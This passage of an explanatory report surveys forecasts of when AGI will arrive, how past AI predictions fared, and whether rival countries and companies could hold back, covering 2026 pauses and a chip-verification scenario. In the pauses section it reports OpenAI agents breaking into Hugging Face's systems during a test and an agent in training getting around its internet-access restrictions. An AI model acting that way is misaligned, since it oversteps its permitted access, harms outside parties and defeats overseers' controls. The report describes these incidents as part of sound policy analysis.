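So about two-thirds thought AGI already existed or would within five years. But 52.4% said AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be. About 54 people said a breakthrough was needed, and only 35 did not say that AGI already existed or would within five years. At least 19 people must therefore have thought that AGI needed a breakthrough and that it was already here or less than five years away.

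Some people who doubt current methods may expect a breakthrough soon, and others may believe that one has already happened, so their doubts are poor evidence that AGI will arrive late. As Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* points out, the claim that AGI already exists shows that researchers still disagree about how to define it.

The poll is too small to be strong evidence, and press accounts give no response rate. It took place weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and leading executives announced that AGI was here, which may have influenced some of the answers. But it is one of the few surveys of researchers from the second half of 2026, and its forecast dates are far earlier than those in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. It is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from the easier definition and how much from two years of progress.

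### What company leaders and their critics expect

The heads of AI companies generally predict earlier dates for AGI than survey respondents do. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that leaders of the top laboratories were among those who expected AGI within one to four years. *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’* (Barfield, 2025) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view". Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AGI "could come as early as 2026".

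Barfield reports that many academics dismissed such statements as marketing. Early dates help companies attract investors, staff and customers. The statements are also hard to test. The claim that AGI "could come as early as 2026" is compatible with a median forecast of 2027 or 2040, and it would not be false if AGI took another thirty years.

Some executives have since claimed that AGI already exists. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Both were talking about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just released. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition of AGI or a test for it. Such claims show how loosely people use the term and add little to the evidence about when machines will match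 human abilities.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in late November 2026, after the recent results in mathematics and physics, according to Inc. Russia. He works for a company that sells AI, but his forecast is harder to dismiss as marketing because around 2000, long before there was much money in saying so, he already expected AGI in the late 2020s.

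Executives do not all agree. Gizmodo reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", and that Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce has called the excitement about AGI "hypnosis". Both companies sell AI products, so commercial interest does not always lead people to predict AGI soon. A company that mainly sells AI tools for offices may do better if customers think of AI as ordinary software.

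The best-known sceptics object mainly to current methods. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they learn from text and have no good model of the physical world. In October 2024 he said that his preferred alternative would take years to build, if not a decade. That would put human-level AI in the mid-2030s or somewhat later, which is earlier than the date in the AI Impacts survey. He has also said repeatedly that he has no doubt machines will eventually surpass human intelligence. LeCun now has a commercial interest of his own, since he left Meta to found a company that uses his preferred approach.

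Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, has preferred to give dates by which AGI will not have arrived. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that it would not exist by the end of 2029. Two years later he bet the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage that AI would not be able to do eight of ten difficult tasks, such as writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, by the end of 2027. Losing either bet would be strong evidence that he had underestimated AI, but AGI could still arrive as soon as 2031 if he won both.

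LeCun and Legg therefore largely agree that human-level AI is coming, but disagree by perhaps ten years about when, and about which technology will succeed. Their forecasting records offer little help in choosing between them. When Epoch AI compared forecasts of AI progress in 2025, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

### How many experts say "never"?

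A survey that asks only for a date cannot show how many people reject the idea that true AI is inevitable. A few have asked more directly:

| Survey | What respondents answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | Machines will never simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | The chance of HLMI will never reach 90% | 16.5% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | The chance of HLMI will never reach 50% | 4.1% |
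| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Disagree that AGI is inevitable | 24% |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | AGI is not achievable | 3.9% |

The highest figure comes from a conference at Dartmouth College marking fifty years since the 1956 summer project. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results from the organisers. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 said "never", and another 50 said it would take more than fifty years. The audience included all the living participants of the original project, so it was not hostile to AI.

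The wording probably explains much of the result. The question covered learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence", so someone who expected machines to do all useful work might still have said "never" because they doubted that machines could simulate humour or grief. At the same conference, only 14% said that people would never understand the brain's organisation well enough to simulate human thought. The number of voters varied between questions, but many who said "never" to the first must have either thought such an understanding was possible or not voted on the second.

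Responses to Müller and Bostrom's survey show that some people tick such boxes without much thought. In a list of methods that might lead to HLMI, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, selected "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet only two of the 170 respondents said that HLMI would never have even a 10% chance of existing. Nearly all of the 30 therefore gave a year by which HLMI might exist, despite having said that no method would ever contribute to it.

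The Cybernews figure of 3.9% represents four of 103 respondents. If those 103 were a random sample, the true share among AI researchers could be from about 1% to 10%. The difference between 41% in 2006 and 3.9% in 2026 doesn't measure how much opinion has changed, because the two polls asked different groups different questions. It is safer to conclude that very few AI researchers today think AGI is impossible. Many more of them believe it is possible than agree on any particular date.

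There is less agreement about whether AGI is inevitable. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, six times as many researchers disagreed with the statement about inevitability as called AGI unachievable in the Cybernews poll, and another quarter took neither side. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 20% chance that most of the panel would not recognise AGI by 2100.

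None of these surveys distinguished people who expect researchers to fail to build AGI from people who expect a decision to stop trying. A researcher who thought governments would eventually ban AGI could consistently have disagreed that it was inevitable, rejected the answer that it was unachievable, and given AI Impacts an early date for HLMI. Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten of O'Donovan's respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour.

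## How past forecasts of AI have fared

Researchers have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive for more than seventy years, so some of their forecasts are old enough to check. The famous failed forecasts were too early, but in recent years AI has often reached particular goals sooner than forecasters expected.

### Any work by 1985

Herbert Simon, who helped write one of the first AI programs and later won the Nobel Prize in economics, made the best-known failed prediction. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he wrote that "machines will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" that a man can do. This is close to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as Grace and colleagues define it, except that Simon set no condition about cost. In 1985, robots could weld cars, but no machine could hold an ordinary conversation or clear a table.

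Simon had already made a wrong forecast in 1958, when he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, 39 years later.

Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* suggests that some of the earliest AI researchers, but not all, thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades of work. According to Moravec, John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years. Chess may have encouraged this optimism, because some researchers wrongly believed that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human intellect. Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of positions and could do nothing else, so even a correct forecast of when computers would master chess would have been a poor guide to when human-level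 AI would arrive.

Turing's forecast did better. He predicted that by about 2000 a machine would fool the interrogator in his game at least 30% of the time. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Turing's prediction came true, but up to 25 years late.

By the early 1970s the optimists were in a minority. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to AI. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, their forecasts for human-level intelligence split fairly evenly between about 20 years, about 50 years, and longer than that. Little is known about how the poll worked, or whether Michie ran it himself. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) pointed out that almost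 three-quarters of the answers had not yet proved wrong. The 50-year forecasts ran out in 2022, so by most definitions only the longest forecasts can still be right. Bold predictions are easier to remember than cautious ones, so the famous quotations probably make the field look more optimistic than it was.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

A few quotations cannot show how well people forecast AI in general. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, tried to find out from a larger collection, which they put together as follows:

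1. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.
2. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance.
3. If someone had dated only a weaker kind of AI, or superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.
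4. He labelled each prediction as coming from an expert, such as an AI researcher, or a non-expert, such as a journalist.

The predictions differed enormously, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. The most popular choice was a date 16 to 25 years ahead:

| | Predictions | 16 to 25 years ahead | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 62 | 21 | 34% |
| Non-experts | 33 | 13 | 39% |
| All | 95 | 34 | 36% |

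Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and that both looked like the 15 predictions that had already failed. Most of the failed predictions were made before the 1980s and 1990s, when interest in AI collapsed. Armstrong and Sotala suspected that everyone was using similar psychological shortcuts. A date about twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem important, and the researcher may have retired before anyone can check the prediction.

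They had expected experts to do badly. People learn to judge things well when they get quick, clear feedback, as weather forecasters do every day. Someone who predicts human-level AI for 2040 gets no feedback until 2040. Forecasts are also more reliable for "grind", a known amount of hard work, than for insight. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of insight, and thought its age suggested that a proof was probably not close. Alpöge published a proof with Claude 14 years later, in November 2026. This illustrates how hard such events are to predict, though it doesn't make their remark unreasonable.

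Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found a mistake in Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts. The published data had no column separating the two groups, and the column they had used recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. When AI Impacts compared groups properly, it found that people working on AGI were about as optimistic as futurists and expected human-level AI substantially sooner than other AI researchers did. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so the gap between the two groups of researchers doesn't show that those working on AGI know more.

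The claim that experts and non-experts make the same predictions therefore no longer holds. The findings that forecasts disagree widely and cluster at 16 to 25 years ahead still hold, because neither depends on who counts as an expert. Nobody has shown which group is more accurate. Even with correct labels, two groups that typically predict AI equally far ahead could differ greatly in how often they are right.

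The cluster is also weaker evidence against the forecasters than it looks. Someone who believes that human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will always give it about a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, since 0.966²⁰ is about 0.5. Their forecast date would move one year later every year without any dishonesty or wishful thinking. The dates in recent surveys have instead moved earlier, although AI Impacts' latest date for HLMI was still 18 years away when respondents gave it, which falls within the old cluster.

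In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five cases in detail. One was the proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, whose organisers thought ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer. The study again found that experts were overconfident and that explicit models did better than unaided judgement.

### Do people expect AI just before they die?

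Another popular explanation for bad forecasts is that people predict the technology they hope will save them from death. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named this the Maes–Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the writer Joel Garreau. The strict version is that people expect AI to arrive towards the very end of their own lives.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22%, put human-level AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the 55 predictions had been spread evenly over the 60 years around that point, about nine would have fallen in the same window. So the data give almost no support to the strict version of the law.

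A looser version of the claim, that people like to expect AI within their lifetimes, is harder to test. A 30-year-old who predicts AI in 20 years fits it whether she hoped to benefit from AI or simply followed the evidence.

### Goals that AI reached early

The clearest examples of overly cautious forecasts come from mathematics. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on MATH, a collection of problems from school competitions. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but the actual score was about 50%.

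AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a very hard contest for school pupils, surprised even skilled forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold.

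Forecasts about physical tasks have more often been too optimistic. Moravec predicted robots that would take out the rubbish by 2010, and Elon Musk promised in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Whether forecasts turn out too optimistic or too pessimistic therefore depends partly on the kind of task, and the Olympiad alone gives a misleading impression of the record.

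A fairer test is to collect many forecasts before the results are known. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would do in 2025. Most had some experience in AI, but usually no more than five years of it, and half expected HLMI by 2030. The survey covered five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
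| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters did well on the whole, although OpenAI's o3 model made two of the questions easier. Soon after the survey opened, o3 raised the best scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench Verified, and some forecasters knew those scores when they answered. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where AI progressed faster than forecasters expected. One reason may be that they thought companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores.

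Coding was the exception to the pattern of caution, since the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Flaws in the benchmark may partly explain this. In February 2026 OpenAI audited the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. These faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that had not seen the answers could hardly score much above 84%.

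The same people did worse on questions about risk. They had to say how likely OpenAI was to raise its official risk level in several areas. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability of models to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three levels rose. One way to score such answers is to square each error and take the average, so that lower is better:

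(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 = 0.26.

Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The results show no sign of skill, though three questions are far too few to prove a lack of it.

The forecasters also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when the result was about 0.6%. Forecasters can predict benchmark scores by extending past trends, but Epoch AI thinks a shortage of good data may explain why their forecasts of real-world effects were worse.

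### Grading AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* made many numerical predictions, which its authors have since graded. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compared actual progress on each measure with the predicted progress and estimated that AI was advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace overall.

In the scenario the group published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that becomes 32 to 51 months, which moves the events to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group preferred a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030 because it expected growth in computing power to slow.

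Individual results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 66% of the pace on the graph the group had published. However, that graph contained an error, and the horizon was slightly ahead of the corrected version.

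The overall score depended on how the group combined the scores. The 15 predictions had a mean score of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of them were about computing power, so the group averaged the scores by category instead.

One of the lowest scores, 17%, was for how much AI was speeding up research on AI software. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the group said the score was low mostly because the group had changed its mind about how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. The score therefore reflects a wrong starting point more than slow progress since then.

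By August the AI Futures Project had raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may come from no longer counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the failed one for SWE-bench Verified. The group thought the scenario's account of early 2026, when companies automate much of their coding, had been very accurate. The account of mid-2026 was less accurate, because China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects into one national effort. The largest numerical error was again about public attention to AI, which the scenario had overestimated.

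In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that if METR's findings at Anthropic were right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. According to Zvi, METR's own team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. The assessment of the measure that matters most for the scenario thus went from far behind schedule to ahead of it within a few months, largely because of one report. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who wrote that the redacted report "is missing too much" to be convincing. Naam reaches the opposite conclusion from data on real work. He finds that between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* had predicted.

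The authors deserve credit for making predictions precise enough to fail and for publishing the failures. But people who grade their own forecasts have to make many small decisions about what to count. Ray Kurzweil judged 86% of his predictions for 2009 correct. *Futurist predictions*, Luu's review of several futurists, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. The two assessments covered different predictions, but a gap this large must also come from how strictly each person graded them.

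### Does skill at short forecasts carry over?

Short-range forecasts can build a track record. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the following year, which its authors grade in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they counted 33 (48%) as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That success rate is hard to interpret without a probability for each prediction, because forecasters can raise their rate by making safer predictions.

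In the 2025 survey, people's dates for human-level AI made no clear difference to how accurate their short-term forecasts were. The survey therefore gives no reason to think that people who are good at short-term forecasts are also better at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI suggests this is because two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about human-level AI, if only one of them thinks benchmarks measure progress towards it. In that case, no benchmark result can settle their disagreement.

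Cotra came third out of the 421 people in that survey, so she is good at predicting AI a year ahead. Yet within two years she had shortened her own long-range forecast by ten years. A comment under a copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong quotes Scott Alexander's explanation. She was close to right about how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. But her estimate of how fast algorithms improve was far too low, because she based it mainly on one study of image recognition, where most of the easy improvements had already been made. This mistake would hardly have affected a one-year forecast, but it made her thirty-year forecast much too late.

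Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be far less certain about any date for human-level AI. That applies to late dates as well as early ones. Unless one thinks AGI already exists, every forecast of it whose date has passed was too early. But the record could not have shown anything else, because nobody can show that a forecast was too late until human-level AI arrives. If it arrives in 2030, the surveys that gave 2042 and 2050 will be the first forecasts shown to be much too late.

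## Whether people could choose not to build it

Most forecasts of AI assume that nobody deliberately slows it down. Unconditional inevitability is the claim that someone will eventually build true AI whatever people decide. The claim is false if people can indefinitely choose not to build a machine that they know how to build.

### Why someone might always build it

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding may change the order in which capabilities arrive, but Bostrom reasoned that better tools and understanding would eventually make even a neglected technology easy enough to build with very little effort. Babbage's Analytical Engine fits this pattern.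 Nobody finished it, but electronic computers provided the same capability about a century later.

Chalmers argued only that AI will arrive if nothing prevents it. The conjecture is stronger, because its only exception is a general end to technological development. Bostrom named two ways it could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though the rest of science continued. A permanent worldwide ban on true AI would be an example of the second, so anyone who cites the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail is assuming the point in dispute.

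The history of invention suggests that no single inventor is indispensable once the necessary knowledge exists. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, for example, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. The same is probably true of AI, since several companies are building similar models by similar methods. If ten groups could each build true AI, and each independently had a 90% chance of deciding against it, the chance that all ten would hold back would be only about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

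That calculation treats the ten decisions as independent, but they would not be independent under a law or a treaty. Ogburn and Thomas also listed only inventions that people had made, so their list cannot show how often governments prevent an invention.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a reason to expect governments to fail. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), he examined the view that technology follows its own course and societies have to adapt to it. Dafoe accepted that people choose which technologies to use, but argued that military and economic competition determines which of those choices last. A society that refuses a powerful technology may lose wars or markets to one that accepts it, and then has to copy its rival or submit to it. Over centuries, the technologies that remain are those that gave their users an advantage, regardless of what people wanted.

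In a commonly cited example, Japan's rulers restricted firearms for about two centuries after the country's civil wars ended, which was safe as long as no stronger power threatened them. American warships arrived in 1853, and within about twenty years Japan was building a modern army.

This kind of selection works only if there is a rival and the technology helps its owner. Many AI researchers worry that nobody could control a superintelligence, and an uncontrolled one might not help its makers against a rival. So whether competition forces people to build one depends on how dangerous they think it is.

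### The race as a game

A simple game shows how much this belief matters. Two rival countries, A and B, each decide whether to build superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. A country that builds alone gains 10 and its rival loses 10, while if both build, the advantages cancel out. Superintelligence may also cause a disaster that costs each country 100. The chance of disaster is p if one country builds alone and q, a higher figure, if both race and take less care. The average scores, with A's first, are:

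| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10 − 100p, 10 − 100p |
| A builds | 10 − 100p, −10 − 100p | −100q, −100q |

Suppose both governments think the danger is small, with p at 2% and q at 5%. If B holds back, A scores 8 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A scores −5 by building and −12 by holding back. A therefore does better by building whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both build and score −5, although each would have scored 0 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, the situation people usually have in mind when they say an AI race cannot stop.

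Now suppose that both governments put p at 15% and q at 20%. If B holds back, A scores −5 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A scores −20 by building and −25 by holding back. Each country therefore does best by matching the other. If both expect restraint, neither gains by building, and A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to do so.

Verification can supply that confidence, and can even make restraint stable when the danger seems small. In the earlier case of 2% and 5%, suppose the countries agree to hold back and each has a chance d of detecting a secret project early enough to start its own. A country that cheats scores −5 if its rival detects the project in time and 8 if not, so it gains from cheating only if 8(1 − d) − 5d is more than 0. If the chance of detection is above about 62%, both countries do better by keeping the agreement.

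In this game, one confident government is enough to restart the race. If A puts the chance of disaster at 2% and B puts it at 15%, A will build unless verification deters it, and B's best response is to build as well, despite its fears. A larger prize also makes restraint harder. If sole possession were worth 50 instead of 10, a country whose rival was holding back would build unless it thought the chance of disaster was above 50%.

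Companies face a similar choice. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project once asked an audience of about a hundred people, some 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies, how big a lead the first company to automate its AI research would have. The typical answer was about three months, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), and the audience expected the company to give up only a third of that lead to develop AI more safely. A show of hands is weak evidence, but it suggests that people in the industry do not expect the leader to slow down much voluntarily.

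### Technologies that people held back

AI Impacts has looked for valuable technologies that people could have developed but did not, which it calls "resisted technological temptations". Any such case would show that competition does not always force people to develop a technology. Its cases include nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers. The table adds three cases from genetics and reproduction, and one from *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a 2022 essay by Katja Grace of AI Impacts.

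| What people held back | For how long | Main reasons | Incentive to go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some experiments with recombinant DNA | From July 1974 until 1975 or 1976 | Fear of creating dangerous microbes | Strong for scientists, and soon for business |
| Cloning to produce a human baby | About 30 years so far | Danger to the child, moral objections, national bans | Weak |
| Editing genes that children inherit | Since 2018, after one scientist did it | Danger to the child, moral objections, threat of prison | Moderate, and possibly growing |
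| Vaccines against group A streptococcus, in the United States | 1979 to 2006 | Illness among children in an early trial | Strong for public health, weak for companies |
| New nuclear power stations in the United States | No new construction permits from 1978 to 2012 | High costs, fear of accidents | Strong, but coal and gas were available |
| Cooling the climate with particles in the upper atmosphere | About 50 years so far | Unknown side effects, political objections | Potentially huge for the world, small for any one company |

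AI researchers cite the recombinant DNA moratorium more often than any other case. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and they did. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable precautions. Official American guidelines followed in 1976. The company Genentech opened the same year and had bacteria making human insulin by 1978. Scientists paused the experiments despite a strong incentive to continue, but only until they had agreed on safety rules.

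Human cloning has stayed off limits for much longer. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 after 277 attempts, and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2017, so cloning a person is probably feasible, though nobody has shown that they have done it. But the incentive to clone people is far weaker than the incentive to build AI. A clone would give its parents little they could not get another way, and a country full of clones would have no obvious advantage over its neighbours.

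Gene editing is a closer comparison, since parents might one day pay a great deal for healthier or cleverer children, and governments might see an advantage in it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, even though the work had put China ahead of its rivals. But this restraint has lasted only eight years, while the technique was still too dangerous for most people to want it. In 2025 the American company Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether it could be made safe.

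There was more to gain in the other cases, but the gains rarely went to whoever could have acted. Group A streptococcus kills about half a million people a year, mostly in poorer countries, so a vaccine would have saved many lives without making its manufacturer very rich. A country that cooled the climate would pay for it and be blamed for it, while everyone shared the benefit. American utilities could burn coal and gas instead of building reactors. Their restraint did not hold back nuclear technology, because France came to rely on it for most of its electricity.

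The people who decide whether to build AI stand to gain large private profits and possibly a military advantage from it, so a weapon is a better test of whether they would hold back. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, partly because it already had nuclear ones, and in 1972 it signed a convention banning them, along with the Soviet Union and many other countries. The convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. The game predicts this kind of cheating when one side sees an advantage in it and is unlikely to be caught.

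None of these cases is a good match for AI. They show that people don't always develop whatever they can, but they are weak evidence that rival powers would permanently give up something as valuable as AI.

### Letters and pauses in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about dangerous technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Tens of thousands of people soon signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, but AI companies continued trying to build it.

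By the following summer, some of the pressure came from inside the industry. In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking governments to "pace" the most advanced AI, meaning to delay when AI reaches a given level of capability.

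Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, replied that there was good evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but that it was less clear how much this would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. They would wait until AI crossed a stated danger threshold and then encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They were not certain that even this would do more good than harm, but wanted governments to prepare because otherwise the option would not exist.

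The first real pauses followed an accident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

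On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed support. Later that month OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, but by November the company had a successor to GPT-6 Astra.

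On 30 November Amodei published a second part. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees to work such as safety. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay, which makes it better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he also said Anthropic would wait longer if its security was not good enough by January, though smaller research projects continued.

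Six weeks is a short time even in AI. If METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 30% in six weeks, so a complete halt of that length would have meant losing at most that much growth. There was no obvious financial cost either. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its share price rose 16% on the day the essay appeared, although other good news for investors also came out that day.

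A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's account of its September pause illustrates the dilemma in the game. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards.

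Amodei wants Congress to solve it with a law. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* describes one of his ideas, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help develop the next one. He compares such delays to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. An agreement between the companies alone might break competition law, since rivals that jointly hold back a product can look like a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, doesn't think the industry needs to slow down.

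The American government has been willing to test AI but not to slow it, and none of the steps it took from June to September limits what anyone may build. In June President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary evaluations of advanced models, and in August the White House was planning to vet such models before wide release. Trump was sceptical of Amodei's September appeal. At the end of that month he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, which has no legal force. The United States and China also agreed in September to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

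Some restraint comes from local politics. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reports that the governor of New York stopped construction of new data centres above 50 megawatts for a year. Companies can build in other states, so this may inconvenience them more than it delays them.

Two of the leading companies paused in 2026 while their rivals kept working, which makes it harder to argue that competition rules out any restraint. But the pauses lasted only weeks, and both companies still intend to build more capable AI.

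### How governments could gain ten years

The most detailed plan for a longer delay is *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, just before AI would have taken over AI research. The deal delays superintelligence until 2040. It would otherwise have arrived in 2030, according to the group's announcement.

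Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains how the deal works without either country trusting the other:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They can do this because only a few companies design such chips and only a few factories make them.
2. They trace the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres so large that nobody could hide them, and sales records lead to many of the rest. The group estimates that governments could find 98.5% of them.
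3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where inspectors and monitoring equipment from the other country can check what the chips are doing.
4. They set a ceiling on the capability of AI and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the most gifted people, and use those systems to work out how to control more capable ones.

The scenario delays superintelligence but not true AI by most definitions, because machines as capable as the best human minds exist years before 2040. So even a successful deal of this kind would not refute the claim that true AI is inevitable.

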